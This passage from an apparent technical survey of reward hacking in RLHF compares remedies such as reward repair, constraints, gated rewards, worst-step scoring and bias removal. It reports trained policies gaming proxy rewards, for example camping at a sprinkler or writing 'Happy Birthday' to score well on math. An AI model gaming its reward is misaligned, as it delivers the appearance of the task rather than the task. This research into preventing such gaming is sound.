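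Three of the four test tasks come from Pan and colleagues' work on faulty rewards. The fourth is a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Resulting behaviour | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps restrictions high even when infections are low | Imitates real government strategies |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | Saves money at the patient's expense | Imitates a few runs of a standard insulin controller |
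| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a simulated human driver |
| Tomatoes | Also gives reward for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters three of the nine tomatoes |

These experiments used simulated preferences instead of human judgments. A program sampled each preference from the Bradley-Terry model, using the true reward. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task, and the researchers acknowledge that getting this many from experts would cost too much.

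They measured every policy on the true reward, scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained directly on the true reward scores 1. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, training on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy, and other ways of learning a correction. After two rounds of repair, PBRR scored well above all of them in three tasks and matched learning from scratch in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and it always beat its reference policy. Some alternatives eventually caught up, but their scores swung up and down from round to round, so a designer who could not measure the true reward would not know when to stop.

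These results are averages over only three independent runs (random seeds). The researchers later added six more, mostly with fewer rounds. Across all nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of each task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun. Requiring a significant difference in only one round is a lenient standard, because it gives each test several chances to succeed.

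The pandemic task is the clearest case of a reward that leaves something out. The correction learned from comparisons was good enough to train new policies to near-optimal performance. The network received the state and action at every step, which was apparently enough for it to learn when restrictions were excessive, as we would expect if the objection is right.

PBRR needs an informative proxy. When the researchers replaced the proxy in the tomato task with a random network, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance. It also did worse in that task when they doubled the noise in the judgements, which would lower a 90 percent chance of a correct comparison to 75 percent. The reference policy mattered less, and a randomly initialised one worked about as well.

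A repaired reward can still fail under more training. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards can fail when reused to train new policies. The rewards repaired by PBRR mostly avoided this problem. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, training for longer than in the repair rounds left performance unchanged or improved it, but in the glucose task, performance on the true reward eventually deteriorated. The PBRR researchers suggest training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, which would stop training before performance deteriorates. PBRR therefore reduced hacking in the glucose task but did not prevent it.

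### The same correction with different comparisons

Adding a learned correction does not by itself explain these results. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) also add one to an existing proxy in *Residual Reward Models*. Their correction takes the state, the action and the proxy's value as inputs, and its output always lies between −1 and 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method, and it did worse than PBRR in the pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks.

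The main difference is in which trajectories are compared. Residual reward modelling compares the current policy's trajectories with one another, choosing the pairs on which the predictions of several copies of the correction network differ most. In the tomato task, the first policy went straight to the sprinkler, sometimes passing three tomatoes on the way. Judges preferred runs that visited more of these tomatoes, so fitting the network to their preferences raised the reward for visiting them. The next policy stayed in the same part of the grid, and the judges never saw a run that reached the other tomatoes. The correction network could have represented the right reward, but its data didn't cover most of the garden.

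The loss also mattered. When the researchers gave residual reward modelling the three-part loss, it still needed more comparisons than PBRR everywhere except in traffic. When they gave PBRR the standard loss, its performance became lower and less stable in all four tasks. Judges in the tomato task usually preferred the reference policy's runs at first, so the standard loss raised the reward for whatever that policy did. The trained policy then copied its three tomatoes and ignored the rest. (The comparison between the two methods is not perfectly clean, because only the residual model had a limit on the size of its correction.)

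Residual reward modelling works well on robot tasks. Cao and colleagues tested it on eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each, and it learned faster than a standard method that fits a reward from scratch. It also handled wrong labels better. When 10 percent of the judgements in a button-pressing task were wrong, residual reward modelling with a hand-written proxy succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.0 percent for the standard method. With 15 percent wrong, the success rates fell to 46.0 and 2.3 percent. A real robot arm trained in simulation with residual reward modelling picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95 percent of attempts, while the standard method never succeeded.

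Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robot proxies already led the policy towards the goal, which made the policy's own attempts worth comparing. A result from Cao and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they reversed the sign of a proxy, their method still reached 100 percent success, although a policy trained on the reversed proxy alone learned nothing useful. But a reversed proxy still measures the right quantity. The correction network takes the proxy's value as input, so it only has to learn that lower is better. This resembles correcting a wrong weight, which is easier than discovering tomatoes that the policy never visits.

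### Refitting the reward model during training

A reward model can also change while the policy is learning. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cooper* on small language models learning mathematics. Their reward model takes a question, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. They froze this model in one condition and updated it at every training step in the other, called Cooper.

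With the frozen reward model, the average reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 and accuracy on test problems collapsed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the two policies trained, fell from 54.6 percent on the MATH500 benchmark before training to 29.7 percent at the end. Its average over five benchmarks fell from about 55 percent to 29 percent. (The paper gives the second average as 38.9, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.) With the refitted reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and Qwen's accuracy on MATH500 rose to 58 percent. The other policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

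Cooper's new labels come from a rule-based checker called Math-Verify, which extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference answer. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and one that the checker accepts becomes the winner of a new comparison. A second language model rewrites that solution to end in a wrong answer, and the rewrite becomes the loser once the checker confirms that its answer is wrong. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions the checker accepted were correct, so its acceptances were reliable, but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions.

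Cooper changes only the reward's parameters, so it supports the objection. Refitting the reward model avoided a collapse that occurred when it stayed frozen. However, the method needs answers that a program can check, and a program can't check essays or medical advice in the same way. The reward model also added little. Cooper averaged 58.0 percent across the five benchmarks, compared with 57.5 percent for training directly on the checker's verdicts. Training lasted ten passes through 10,000 problems, and a longer run might have exposed new weaknesses.

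Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, look for a reward model's mistakes without an answer checker. They start with a language model that tends to write preferred answers. At each step, they take several of its likely next words and favour the one that the reward model scores lowest, which should produce a good answer with a bad score. They produce bad answers with good scores by using a model trained on reversed preferences and favouring the word with the highest score. Whenever the reward model ranks one of these answers wrongly, they add a corrected comparison to its training data.

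Adding corrections for about 5 percent of the training pairs made the reward model more robust, on average, to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, and it remained as accurate on ordinary pairs. The new labels assume that each language model writes the kind of answer it learned to write from the original preferences. If those preferences don't reflect a problem, the new comparisons probably won't either. Pathmanathan and Huang present the method as a supplement to other defences against reward hacking.

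### Different rewards that fit the same comparisons

Even unlimited comparisons may not determine the reward, as the Pell Grant example showed. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term partial identifiability for cases where several rewards are equally plausible given the feedback. In the tomato task, for example, the true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned a reward from scratch, the training data included many pairs in which the run that visited more tomatoes was preferred. Those comparisons fit both the true reward and one that counts every visit. After 1,800 comparisons, the network rewarded every visit, and the policy stayed at a single tomato, collecting the reward repeatedly.

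Ambiguity of this kind is sometimes harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact test. Let $f(R)$ be everything that unlimited data would reveal if $R$ were the true reward, and let $h(R)$ be what the designer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of rewards,

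$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; h(R_1) = h(R_2).$$

In other words, any two rewards that the data cannot tell apart must lead to the same result.

Comparisons of complete trajectories pass this test if judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the environment stays the same. The data then determine the reward except for its values on events that can never happen and changes of the form $R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is a function of the state with the same value in every starting state. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the one from the starting state, so every trajectory's total reward shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

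Judges who never make mistakes reveal which outcomes they prefer, but not by how much. Suppose a courier's trip can turn out well, passably or badly, and judges always rank the three outcomes in that order. Their choices fit values of 10, 8 and 0, but also 10, 2 and 0. One route always turns out passably, while another has an even chance of turning out well or badly, so it is worth 5 on average. The safe route is better under the first set of values, by 8 to 5, but the gamble is better under the second, by 5 to 2. Judges who follow the Bradley-Terry formula make more mistakes when two values are close, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the gaps. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes, and that real people are unlikely to match the assumed model perfectly.

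Depending on what judges compare, preference data can also fail to show whether an agent should finish its task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that two rewards differing only by a constant can have different best policies but produce identical preferences. For example, a robot might receive −1 at every step until it reaches an exit. Adding 2 to each step's reward turns this into +1, and the best policy changes from leaving quickly to never leaving. If judges compare only ten-step clips, the change adds 20 to both clips and no preference changes. Adding a constant is harmless when a chatbot receives one score per response, but not when rewards accumulate over a task of variable length. Comparing clips of different lengths would distinguish the two rewards.

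Preference comparisons don't constrain the reward for events that were impossible during data collection. If a new environment makes such an event possible, its reward depends on how the network happens to generalise. Rewards learned from demonstrations of good behaviour can be even less reliable. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, such a reward may give it any expected value.

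### Low average error and poor coverage

A reward model can be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 responses in the data are good, with a true reward of 1, and the other is bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the good responses correctly but gives the bad one a 2. Its average error is only 0.002, yet the policy that maximises its score gives the bad response every time.

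The same construction works for any average error $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small. If the bad response makes up a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the data, the average error is $\varepsilon$, and the policy still earns 0 when it could have earned 1. A low average error therefore guarantees nothing without a further condition on coverage, which is how well the data include the behaviour that the trained policy will produce. For a given prompt, let $\mu(y)$ be the share of response $y$ in the data and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the trained policy. Then

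$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)| \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\,|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)|, \qquad C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

In the example, $C$ is 1,000, so an average error of 0.002 on the data becomes an error of 2 on the policy's own responses. If the policy produces something the data never include, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

A KL penalty limits how large $C$ can become. If the starting policy gives the bad response once in 1,000 times, the exact solution for KL-penalised training raises its probability to about 96 percent when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only to 0.7 percent when $\beta$ is 0.5. The stronger penalty keeps the bad response rare in this example, but it also slows every genuine improvement.

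Cooper's results fit this account. The reward model that led to the collapse was 89.4 percent accurate on a fixed benchmark of solutions, and the refitted one stayed at around 89.7 percent throughout training. These scores were too similar to predict the different outcomes. The two models probably differed in their accuracy on the unusual solutions that the policy learned to write.

The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's current behavior, as PBRR and Cooper do. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error from the reward model in terms of that model's training error and a coverage coefficient. More comparisons can reduce the training error, and comparisons closer to the policy's own responses can reduce the coefficient. This works less well if the network cannot represent the human reward exactly, because the best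 fit to one policy's responses is then generally not the best fit to the next policy's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that ordinary RLHF may miss the best policy in this case, even with unlimited data for the reward model.

Chance can do similar damage when a dataset has very few examples of some behaviour. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Their example has three possible responses with true rewards between 0 and 1. The best response appears often in the data, and a poor one may appear only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that is worse by a full point still wins 27 percent of the time, so that single comparison can easily favour the poor response. They prove that for any dataset of at least two comparisons, several popular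 methods have at least a roughly 10 percent chance of producing a policy whose average reward is more than 0.15 below the best available. Staying close to the starting policy does not rule this out.

Chance can also make a good response look poor, and training can then damage an already good policy. Rashidinejad and Tian's method, which gives less weight to comparisons that the data cannot support, scored up to 13 points higher than a standard method on a benchmark of chatbot quality.

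If the courier's owner can count near misses and subtracts a fixed amount for each one, this hand-written penalty applies on every route, including those that no judge has compared. A learned penalty applies on a new route only if the network generalises correctly from the trips in its data.

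## Do limits, gates and separate scores work better than one weighted sum?

Enough extra deliveries can still outweigh the courier's fixed penalty for near misses. A constraint sets a limit instead, and no amount of extra reward makes up for exceeding it.

Suppose a system can follow policy X, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, or policy Y, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. Its average cost may not exceed 0.5. If it follows Y a fraction $p$ of the time and X otherwise, its average reward is $4 + 6p$ and its average cost is $p$. The best permitted choice is an even mixture, with an average reward of 7.

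If a fixed penalty of $w$ per unit of cost replaces the limit, X scores 4 and Y scores $10 - w$. If $w$ is below 6, Y scores higher but has twice the permitted cost. If $w$ is above 6, X scores higher but earns 3 units less reward than is possible within the limit. At exactly 6, X, Y and every mixture of them tie at 4, so no fixed penalty makes the even mixture the unique best choice.

### How an adjustable multiplier finds the limit

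The Lagrangian method turns a limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its average cost and $d$ the limit. The method solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is called the multiplier. If a policy's cost exceeds $d$, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the expression as low as you like, so that policy can't be the maximum. If the cost is below $d$, the expression is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the reward. Solving this problem is therefore the same as maximising reward within the limit.

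In the example, the expression is $4 + 6p - \lambda(p - 0.5)$, which equals $4 + 0.5\lambda + p(6 - \lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is below 6, the best $p$ is 1 and the value is $10 - 0.5\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 6, the best $p$ is 0 and the value is $4 + 0.5\lambda$. The lowest value is 7, at $\lambda = 6$, which matches the reward of the even mixture. The multiplier is also the rate at which the reward rises as the limit is loosened, so raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 0.6 to the reward.

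Nobody has to know in advance that the right value is 6. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, the system follows Y, which is 0.5 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once it passes 6, the system switches to X, which is 0.5 under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls and the system switches back to Y. From then on it alternates. Its average cost approaches 0.5 and its average reward approaches 7, but at any moment it is following either X or Y, and a developer who stops at the wrong moment is left with Y.

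With the KL penalty used in preference training, however, a fixed weight can select a mixture. If the starting policy follows Y 90 percent of the time, a weight of about $6 + 2.2\beta$ produces the even mixture. Under a KL penalty, a limit on average cost therefore usually corresponds to some fixed weight, and the multiplier's main benefit is that training finds that weight automatically.

### Limits on the reward

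An early use of this method for language models set limits on the rewards. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured how closely the wording matched a human-written reply, and another measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers treated an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity as the true objective.

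When the researchers trained on either score alone, the true objective rose and then fell, as in the gold-standard experiment. They call the value at which a score stops being useful its proxy point. Because the two scores are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. The researchers estimated the best pair by fitting a surface to the results of their runs.

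The researchers' most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each score at its proxy point. Each score has its own multiplier, which can become negative, so training pushes a score back down if it overshoots. This method outperformed a fixed weighting chosen after the same number of preliminary runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the limits 10 percent too high or too low made the results worse. Another version, which maximised both scores but capped them at their proxy points, did less well, probably because its training was less stable.

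Finding a proxy point requires measurements of the true objective, and a developer who has those could instead stop training when the true objective begins to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that stopping early works poorly with several scores because each stops being useful at a different point. They also found a way to set the limits with less compute, by searching for them within a single training run and periodically checking the true objective. They acknowledge that every version of the method needs some access to the true objective.

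### Limits on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harmful answers. In ordinary preference training, a judge choosing between a refusal and a detailed answer to a dangerous question must weigh safety against helpfulness. Dai and colleagues instead had judges rank answers separately on each, and label every answer safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. Judges agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

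The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The safety data train a cost model, whose score $C(x,y)$ should be higher for the more harmful answer in a pair, positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they limited the average instead:

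$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,C(x,y)\,] + d \le 0$$

In this formula, $d$ is an adjustable margin. An adjustable multiplier enforces the limit during training.

Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, went through three rounds of this training. Human judges labelled 53.08 percent of the original model's answers to a set of test prompts as harmful, but only 2.45 percent of the final model's. They also found the final model more helpful. The limit doesn't account for all of the improvement, because each round also used new preference data, and later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

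A more direct test compared Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations. A finer search might have found a better fixed weight.

The cost score is a proxy too. The cost model correctly classified about 96 percent of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85 percent in the next two. Limiting the average cost also lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, so a policy could meet the limit by making its harmless answers look even safer.

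In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that the cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe rating to a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. They attribute part of the problem to training on comparisons, which requires the cost model to give one answer in each pair a higher cost even when both are harmless. A set of $k$ answers provides $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero.

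Their alternative trains the cost model on safety labels alone. It also replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

In the example with X and Y, any $\lambda$ above 6 now makes the even mixture the single best choice, because costs below 0.5 carry no penalty. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ ensures that the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than $\varepsilon$. In practice, the researchers use a moderate weight without calculating this bound. Human judges preferred their model's answers to those of existing methods in about 60 percent of comparisons.

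This guarantee still covers only the average of a learned cost. Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful, because no optimisation method can settle disagreements about that. Pandit and colleagues label any answer that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, but a chemistry teacher might consider some of those answers safe.

Later methods apply the limit more strictly, to other kinds of models, or at a different stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high confidence that the policy meets the limit, but measures harm with a cost model trained on the same kind of comparisons. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original scheme to models that handle more than text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against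 cost while the model generates an answer.

### Paying for one quality only when another is present

A gate makes one part of the reward depend on another. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, used a gate to train an agent that searches the web for answers to difficult medical questions. They wanted correct answers in a particular format. Their reward is

$$R = c\,(0.8 + 0.2f)$$

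where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of $c$ and $f$ can reproduce this. In a sum, good formatting adds as much to a wrong answer as to a right one, whereas here it adds 0.2 to a right answer and nothing to a wrong one.

The researchers compared this gated reward with one that added the two scores. Both scores rose with the gate. With the sum, the format score rose steadily, but correctness went up and down without clearly improving. The agent had learned to produce some answer, even a wrong one, before running out of space.

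The training algorithm may have made the weighted sum's problem worse. It generates eight attempts at each question and measures each attempt's reward in standard deviations from the group's average. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong but four have the right format. Even a tiny format bonus puts those four one standard deviation above the average and the others one below, so training pushes the agent strongly towards good formatting. With the gate, all eight earn nothing and the question has no effect on training.

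Lin and colleagues' evidence isn't enough to support their conclusion that the gate eliminates reward hacking. A language model judges whether answers are correct, and any wrong answer it accepts receives a reward of at least 0.8. Reinforcement learning with the gated reward raised the agent's scores on two general search benchmarks by about 2 points, but the researchers give no benchmark results for the ungated reward.

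A gate also requires a quality that matters more than the others and is easy to check, such as correctness when a question has one short answer. The same researchers note that people who ask for medical research reports usually have questions with no definitive answer. They also had to filter out questions that were too hard, because an agent that is never correct learns nothing from a gated reward.

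### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Some reward models, called process reward models, score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning normally adds these scores up. Suppose a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, for a total of 1.2. Adding three steps of plausible reflection, each worth 0.9, raises the total to 3.9 without correcting the mistake. The lowest score stays at −0.5. (Robust optimisation uses a similar idea, taking the worst result across several possible rewards.)

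Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules using the same process reward model. To approximate the minimum, they replaced each step's score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and added up the results. When $T$ is small, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. The researchers set $T$ to 0.1.

With the ordinary sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. The policy learned to write steps that discussed the problem without solving it, because those steps scored well. By step 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, the average rose to 48.3 percent, the same as for a policy trained by checking final answers. (The paper gives 49.3 for the minimum, but the five scores it lists average 48.3.)

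Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At around step 270, the process reward rose while the number of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score whether or not anything follows. The minimum may also have contributed, because removing a step can never lower the minimum score of the remaining steps.

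To address this, the researchers gave the policy an extra reward for correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Training became stable, and the average rose to 53.3 percent. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5 percent.

This combination can fail too. When the researchers doubled the process rewards in a run on another model, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in correct answers, which the answer checker accepted. Giving these solutions no credit for correctness helped little, because the policy began producing forms of repetition that their detector missed.

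### Keeping several scores apart

A designer who uses a gate or a limit has to name the quality that matters. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn several dimensions of quality from ordinary comparisons. Their reward model represents each response by three pairs of numbers. If one of these pairs is $(a_i, b_i)$ for response $i$ and $(a_j, b_j)$ for response $j$, the model compares the responses on that dimension by

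$$s(i,j) = b_i a_j - a_i b_j$$

A positive result means response $i$ is preferred, and swapping the responses reverses the sign. Such scores can represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A model that gives each response a single number can't represent these.

During training, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt. On each of the three dimensions, the method averages a response's scores against the other seven, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adds the three results. Without this scaling, the dimension with the largest numbers would dominate the total.

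A drift controller watches for a policy that concentrates on one dimension. It calculates each dimension's share of the variation between responses, $\alpha_l$, and measures how far the current shares have moved from those at the start of training:

$$D = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{\text{now}} \log\frac{\alpha_l^{\text{now}}}{\alpha_l^{\text{start}}}$$

When $D$ exceeds 0.2, the controller multiplies each dimension's weight by $\sqrt{\alpha_l^{\text{start}}/\alpha_l^{\text{now}}}$, rescales the weights to average 1, and increases the KL penalty. Suppose all three shares start at a third, then one grows to 70 percent while the others shrink to 15 percent each. $D$ is now 0.28, so the controller cuts the dominant dimension's weight from 1 to about 0.56 and raises the other two to about 1.22. Unlike methods that remove a known bias from a single score, this controller doesn't need a designer to identify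 the bias first.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers to a set of reference answers, adjusting for length. The table shows results after three passes through the training prompts (epochs), all with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model with one score | 41.92 |
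| New method, one dimension | 44.21 |
| New method, two dimensions | 51.86 |
| New method, three dimensions | 56.51 |
| Three dimensions, scaled together instead of separately | 52.34 |
| Three dimensions, no drift controller | 52.84 |
| New method, six dimensions | 55.74 |

The ordinary reward model learned from the same preference data, so the large gap suggests that the form of the reward matters. The policy trained on the three-dimensional reward also wrote shorter answers than the policy trained on one score, so padding does not explain its advantage.

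The drift controller mattered more as training continued. After five epochs, the win rate was 56.47 percent with the controller and 47.82 percent without it. But without it, the win rate had been 55.92 percent after two epochs, so a developer who stopped then could have come close to the best result with the controller, 56.84 percent after four epochs.

It is also unclear why the controller helped as early as the third epoch. Without it, $D$ was only 0.11 then, well below the controller's activation level, although it may have been higher earlier in the run. Lowering the activation level to 0.05 reduced the win rate to 52.44 percent, slightly worse than with no controller. Umer and colleagues suggest that some concentration on one dimension is legitimate because different prompts call for different qualities.

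Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They prove that the method prefers a balanced policy to one that improves a single dimension, provided the weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed the gain. This is true of any weighted sum, and the method still uses one, with all three dimensions starting at a weight of 1 in the main experiments. It differs from an ordinary sum in that it scales each dimension separately and changes the weights.

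The paper acknowledges that the method can't recover a quality that the reward model fails to represent. The controller has a similar limitation because it compares the three learned dimensions only with their own earlier behaviour. If all three score confident-sounding answers too highly, a policy can exploit them together without changing their shares of the variation, and the controller will not react.

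## Does removing a known bias from the reward remove the hacking or move it?

Designers often know about a bias before training begins. Reward models commonly overrate long answers, for example, and the simplest remedy is to subtract a charge for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n(y)$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the length penalty. With $\lambda = 4$, a 200-token answer loses 8 points and a 170-token answer loses 6.8. The longer answer gets the higher reward only if its reward model score is more than 1.2 points higher.

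A length penalty applies equally to padding and useful detail. ODIN, a 2024 method, was meant to separate the two inside the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a reward model with two outputs, one for features related to length and the other for what people prefer. Developers train the policy on the preference output alone. Like a length penalty, ODIN deals only with a bias that someone has already identified.

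### Compressing what the reward model uses

InfoRM, the method that Miao and colleagues propose, doesn't require anyone to name the bias. An ordinary reward model can use anything in a response that helps to predict the judges' choices, including accidents of the dataset. InfoRM limits how much information gets through. One network, the encoder, turns each response into a list of numbers with random noise added, and a smaller network computes the reward from those noisy numbers alone. Training maximises the average of

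$$\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \kappa\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l\big)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the winning and losing responses. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry one. Each KL term measures how far the encoder's output for that response departs from a fixed bell curve, and $\kappa$ sets the price of departing from it. A number that carries no information about the response can match the bell curve at no cost, so the encoder does best by keeping only information that improves the predictions enough to be worth the price.

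Compression may not remove the length bias. If the judges favoured long answers, length predicts their choices, so the encoder may keep it. Compression should work better when the encoder already records how detailed an answer is, because length is then redundant.

The compressed representation turned out to have another use. When Miao and colleagues plotted responses in it, those that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay far from the starting policy's responses. (Inside a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.) They therefore subtract a penalty for distance during reinforcement learning, and maximise the average of

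$$r(x,y) - \gamma \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here $s$ is the response's representation, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's representations, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between $s$ and $\mu$. The penalty therefore grows fastest in directions where normal responses vary least. The policy can change its wording freely as long as its responses' representations stay within the usual range, whereas a KL penalty applies to any change in the responses' probabilities.

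Miao and colleagues trained four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare their answers. InfoRM beat a standard reward model on every model and dataset. With Llama2-7B on prompts testing helpfulness, it won 58.5 percent of comparisons and lost 13.9 percent. The Llama2-7B policies trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers, and the distance penalty shortened them further.

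The results were weaker on prompts testing harmlessness, where InfoRM's win rate still declined late in training. The table compares InfoRM with a standard reward model plus a KL penalty on these prompts, listing the percentage of wins, then losses.

| Policy | InfoRM alone | InfoRM with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
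| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

On two of the four models, compression alone did worse than an ordinary KL penalty, so the distance penalty provided much of the protection here. The evidence also relies heavily on GPT-4, which rated answer quality and identified the hacked answers. It checked for known problems such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, and could have missed others.

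### Finding suspect features in a finished policy

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) infer what reward would explain the behaviour of a policy already trained with RLHF. They do this by inverting the exact solution for KL-penalised training. If training increased the probability of one response relative to another tenfold, the first response's reward must have been higher by $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

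Beigi and colleagues reconstruct the reward by training a new network on one response from the trained policy and four from the starting policy for each prompt. The network learns to score the trained policy's response highest. Many rewards could explain the same change in behaviour, so the reconstruction need not match the original exactly. In tests on five reward models the researchers already had, the reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of between 0.81 and 0.89 with the original scores.

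The next step breaks the reconstructed reward into parts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, gives

$$\hat R(x,y) = c + \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the response, $\omega_i$ is its fixed effect on the reward, and $c$ is a constant. Beigi and colleagues then take a small set of responses known to be hacked and calculate each feature's average contribution to their reward. They flag a feature if this contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. Features that contribute a lot to every good answer, such as helpfulness, should therefore escape.

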